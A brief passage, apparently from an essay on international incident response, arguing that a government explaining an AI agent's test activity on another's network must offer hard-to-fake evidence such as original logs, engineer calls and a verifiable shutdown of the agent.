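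The figures are invented. The benefit disappears if attackers send false explanations as often as honest governments send true ones. A sender therefore has to offer evidence that an attacker would struggle to fake or be unwilling to give, such as original logs, a call with the engineers who ran the test, and a prompt shutdown of the agent, which the recipient can confirm on its own network.
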